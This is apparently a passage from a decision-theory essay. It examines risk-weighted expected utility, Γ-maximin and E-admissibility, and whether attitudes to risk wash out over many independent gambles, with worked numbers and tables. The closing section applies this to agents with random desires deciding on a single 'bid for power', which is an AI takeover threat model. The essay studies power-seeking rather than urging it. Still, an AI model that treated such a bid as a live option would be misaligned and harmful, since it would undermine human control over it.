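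Agents with random desires can still tend to prefer a sure outcome if they follow Γ-maximin, which ranks acts by their lowest expected utility. Suppose such an agent chooses between a sure world and a coin flip between two others, and knows only that the chance of heads is between ¼ and ¾. It gives the worse of the two worlds a weight of ¾ and prefers the sure world about 59 percent of the time, like an agent with r(p) = p². If it knows the coin is fair, it maximizes expected utility and prefers the sure world half the time. The opposite rule ranks acts by their highest expected utility, and an even mixture of the two kinds of agent restores pairwise neutrality.

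Some other rules only identify which acts are permissible. Under E-admissibility, an agent may choose any act that maximizes expected utility for at least one probability function in its set. With the uncertain coin, only the sure world is permissible in 41 percent of draws, only the coin in another 41 percent, and both in the remaining 18 percent. When both are permissible, the agent's choice depends on something other than its desires and evidence. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that the agent first narrow the permissible acts to those that best preserve its other permissible options, and then use maximin. An agent that follows this procedure tends to keep its options open, but that tendency is built into the rule.

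## Whether attitudes to risk stop mattering over many decisions

Most of the calculations so far cover a single decision or a short sequence. Real agents make thousands of decisions, and good and bad luck tend to cancel out over a long run. Some philosophers conclude that an agent that considers its decisions together will choose almost as an expected utility maximizer would, whatever its risk function. If they are right, drawing attitudes to risk at random makes little difference.

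### A hundred even gambles

Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² values every unit equally and faces an even chance of gaining or losing 1. The gamble is worth −1 + ¼ × 2 = −0.5 to this agent.

To value many such gambles together, we can again use the fact that this agent values a prospect at the expected lower of two independent draws. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them. The total from n even gambles averages 0, so the bundle is worth minus half the expected gap between two independent totals. Because gains and losses are equally likely, that gap has the same distribution as the distance from zero of a total of 2n gambles. This gives

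value of n gambles = −n × C(2n, n)/4ⁿ, or about −√(n/π)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n.

| Gambles taken together | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the bundle | −0.50 | −0.75 | −1.76 | −5.63 | −56.4 |
| Value per gamble | −0.50 | −0.375 | −0.176 | −0.056 | −0.0056 |

The numbers for a bold agent with the dual risk function are the same but positive. For both agents, the effect of risk on the whole bundle grows only in proportion to the square root of n, so the effect per gamble shrinks toward zero.

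Any advantage in expected value grows in proportion to the number of gambles and eventually outweighs the penalty. If we add 0.1 to both outcomes, one gamble is worth −0.4 to the cautious agent, but a hundred together are worth 10 − 5.6 = 4.4. The agent accepts any bundle of 32 or more.

### The case for pooling decisions

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, starts from this case because REU theory seems to explain it so well. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, one bet is worth −$25 and a hundred are worth about $4,155. (Thoma's figure, $4,004.56, is about $150 too low.)

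She then points out that people face small risks like this every day, such as when choosing between cycling to work and taking an unreliable train. A resolute agent's best plan for the whole series is to accept every favourable bet. So if it plans for its whole life, it should accept each bet when it comes, and its caution never shows in small decisions.

An REU theorist could reply that agents may consider their decisions a few at a time. But two of Samuelson's bets are worth −$12.50 and three are worth about $9.40, so the same agent refuses the bets when it considers two together and accepts them when it considers three. Thoma objects that the risk function then no longer describes a steady disposition. Predicting what a random agent will do therefore requires knowing how it groups its decisions as well as knowing r.

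REU theory itself also gives some reason to frame decisions as broadly as possible. Strictly speaking, an outcome describes everything that matters to the agent, such as its total fortune and not just today's winnings (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) call REU "a grand-world theory by nature" and find that, on one natural description of the Allais gambles at that level, Buchak's model is risk-seeking instead of risk-averse.

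The decisions in the series can differ. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that over a long series of different choices, all but "extraordinarily" risk-averse agents would rather always take the option with the higher expected value than always take the other. But the risks must be independent. If a single coin toss settled all hundred of Samuelson's bets, the bundle would be worth −$2,500, a hundred times the value of one bet. Zhao also pools decisions across people, arguing that everyone would prefer a policy that everyone follows. This requires people to value the same total, but agents with separately drawn desires do not.

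Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, reaches a similar conclusion without a series of choices. He considers agents that care about the total amount of value in the world and are very unsure how much there is already. They can do nothing or take a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Taken alone, neither option stochastically dominates the other. But the agents also have to consider the uncertain background total. If each life counts as one unit, success lifts the total to some level x when the background is up to 2 units below x, and failure drops the total below x when the background is less than 1 unit above x. The first range is twice as wide. So if the background's probability density never changes by more than a factor of two within three units, the gamble improves the chance of reaching any given level, and every agent with a strictly increasing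 risk function takes it.

Tarsney's example of a modest background has a 95 percent chance of lying within 500 lives of its average, with tails that thin out exponentially. Suppose the gamble has a 50 percent chance of losing a life and a smaller chance of saving two. Its expected value is positive when the chance of saving two is above 25 percent. With this background, the gamble dominates doing nothing once that chance is above about 25.2 percent, so attitudes to risk can hardly affect the choice.

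The result depends on the tails thinning out slowly enough. Those of a normal distribution thin out too fast, so a sufficiently cautious agent could still refuse the gamble. The result also weakens when the expected value comes from a small chance of a huge prize, because a chance q of success can't raise the probability of reaching any given level by more than q. With the same background, if failure means losing 1 unit and the chance of success is less than about 0.3 percent, no prize is large enough to make the gamble dominate.

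### Wilkinson's reply

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, accepts much of this. Wilkinson proves that for any continuous risk function, an agent following REU prefers an option with a strictly higher expected value if enough independent gambles accompany it. But the theorems have exceptions, which Wilkinson thinks are broad enough to make REU a real alternative to maximizing expected value.

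One exception is a choice between options with equal expected value. A hundred even gambles are worth −5.6 and declining them is worth 0, and adding more gambles widens the difference. With random desires, exact ties almost never occur, so this exception hardly ever applies. Near-ties are common, though, and in those cases attitudes to risk stop mattering only after many gambles. An advantage of 0.1 per gamble required 32 gambles, and an advantage of 0.01 requires nearly 3,200.

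The number of repetitions needed also depends on the agent. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1 percent chance of curing 101 people, which has an expected value of 1.01 cures. For an agent with r(p) = p², the risk penalty on n gambles is about 5.67√n. This agent prefers n gambles to n certain cures only when 0.01n exceeds 5.67√n, which takes about 321,000 repetitions, or 88 years at ten decisions a day. Wilkinson says that 11 repetitions are enough, but 11 gambles are worth only about 1.1 to this agent, compared with 11 for the certain cures. The correction strengthens Wilkinson's case. An expected utility maximizer whose utility is the square root of the number cured prefers the gambles much sooner, after about 2,540 repetitions.

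For some agents, attitudes to risk still matter over many decisions. An agent that looks only at the worst outcome has a discontinuous risk function, so the theorems don't cover it, and it values n even gambles at −n. Pooling also doesn't affect agents with exponential utility, because their willingness to take a bet doesn't depend on what they have already won or lost. Forethought recommends a utility function of this kind for AI systems, so a long series of independent gambles would not reduce the caution that function is meant to produce.

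Wilkinson gives most weight to decisions with unusually high stakes. Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² will face 10,000 independent gambles of plus or minus 1 whatever it does, and is considering one more even gamble of a different size. The table shows how much that gamble lowers the REU of the whole prospect, as a share of the gamble's stake. Taken alone, the gamble would lower REU by 50 percent of its stake.

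| Amount the agent could win or lose | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty as a share of that amount | 0.3% | 2.8% | 24% | 47% | 49.7% |

The total of the 10,000 small gambles has a standard deviation of 100. The gambles make the agent nearly risk-neutral about stakes well below 100 but barely change its attitude to risk for stakes well above 100. Thoma can accept these numbers because her claim is about small stakes, but she concludes that a theory that differs from expected utility theory only over large stakes is no real alternative to it. Wilkinson replies that which theory is right matters most when the stakes are large.

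The last exception concerns agents that are not resolute. A sophisticated agent evaluates its final decision on its own, because nothing comes after it. If it would refuse the last of Samuelson's bets, it has nothing to pool with the one before, so it refuses that too, and so on back to the first. Thoma notes that this reasoning requires the agent to know which bet is last. Wilkinson adds that if the agent will take other risks later anyway, its decisions still come close to maximizing expected value until near the end of its life.

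### Desires that add up and desires for whole worlds

All of these arguments assume that value adds up. In the hundred gambles, a win on one makes up for a loss on another, and Tarsney explicitly assumes that an option's own payoff can be added to the background payoff. Gallow's independent draws don't satisfy this assumption, because you can't infer how much an agent likes a world with 52 wins from how much it likes one with 51 wins and 49 losses.

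We can compare the two pictures using a choice between a sure result and a coin flip between two others, where some number of unrelated coin flips follow either choice. In the additive picture, each small result has its own value, drawn from a normal distribution, and the value of a world is the sum of these. In the whole-world picture, each complete sequence of results has its own value, unrelated to the rest. The table gives the probability that an agent with r(p) = p² and an expected utility maximizer with the same desires choose differently. The figures are new calculations, and those for cases with later flips are approximate.

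| Later coin flips | Values add up | Whole-world values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 0.65% | 12.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.065% | 12.2% |

In the additive picture, pooling works as its defenders say, because the later flips already make the gap between two draws so wide that one more flip barely widens it. With a hundred later flips, the average penalty for the first flip falls from 0.28σ to about 0.02σ.

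In the whole-world picture, the later flips make disagreement slightly more common. Each act now leads to a very large number N of equally likely worlds, and the agent values it at the average of their values minus half the average gap between them. Chance differences in the averages have a standard deviation of σ/√N, and those in the half-gaps have one of about 0.40σ/√N. The differences in the half-gaps therefore shrink at the same rate and never become negligible by comparison. The two quantities are uncorrelated, because reversing an agent's desires reverses the sign of the average but does not change the gaps. The agents disagree when the difference in half-gaps outweighs the difference in averages. By the angle argument used earlier, this has a probability of arctan(0.40)/π, or about 12 percent.

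These disagreements favour each act about equally often, so random agents with r(p) = p² still choose the sure result close to half the time. Under either picture, we can therefore often ignore attitudes to risk if we want only the overall odds between two very uncertain acts. But when we predict a particular agent's choice from its known desires, we can ignore them only if those desires add up.

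Neither picture is realistic on its own. An agent that wants many separate things, such as patients cured in different towns, is close to the additive picture, while one that wants a particular pattern, such as a finished cathedral, is closer to Gallow's, because half a cathedral may be worth nothing to it.

### A single bid for power

A bid for power is poorly suited to pooling with other decisions, even when values add up across them. It is unlikely to happen often, and its stakes may exceed those of everything else the agent will ever decide, which puts it at the right-hand end of the table of stakes. For the same reason, Zhao excludes a decision that far outweighs the rest of the series.

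The consequences of a bid for power are also tied together. Suppose an agent with the risk function r(p) = p² wants 10,000 separate goods, each worth 1. If it has an independent even chance of getting each good, the whole prospect is worth about 4,972, close to its expected value of 5,000. If one bid for power has an even chance of securing all the goods and otherwise secures none, the prospect is worth 2,500. The values of the goods add up in the same way in both cases, but in the second a single event decides whether the agent gets all of them, so gains on some goods can't offset losses on others.

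The same holds if the values are random. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure set of a hundred goods and a bid that leads to one of two other sets with equal probability. Each set's value is the sum of a hundred normal draws, so the three values are themselves draws from one normal distribution. An agent with r(p) = p² therefore prefers the sure set 59 percent of the time, as it would if each set held only one good. Failure may also end the agent's decisions, leaving no later ones to make up the loss. So the wide differences between cautious and bold agents in how much risk they would accept for power remain almost as large.

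Tarsney's argument suggests this could be wrong for one kind of agent. If an agent cares about the total value in the whole universe, and its uncertainty about that total is far larger than the difference control of one planet could make, then even a bid for that planet is a small gamble relative to this background uncertainty. With tails like those in Tarsney's example, such an agent would mostly go by expected value, whatever its risk function, unless the bid was very unlikely to succeed. But this requires values that add up across places the agent will never affect, and drawing the values of whole worlds independently almost never produces such desires. Assuming that agents have such desires would also make the values of similar worlds correlated, so Gallow's result about leaving less to chance, which relies on independence, would need a new proof.
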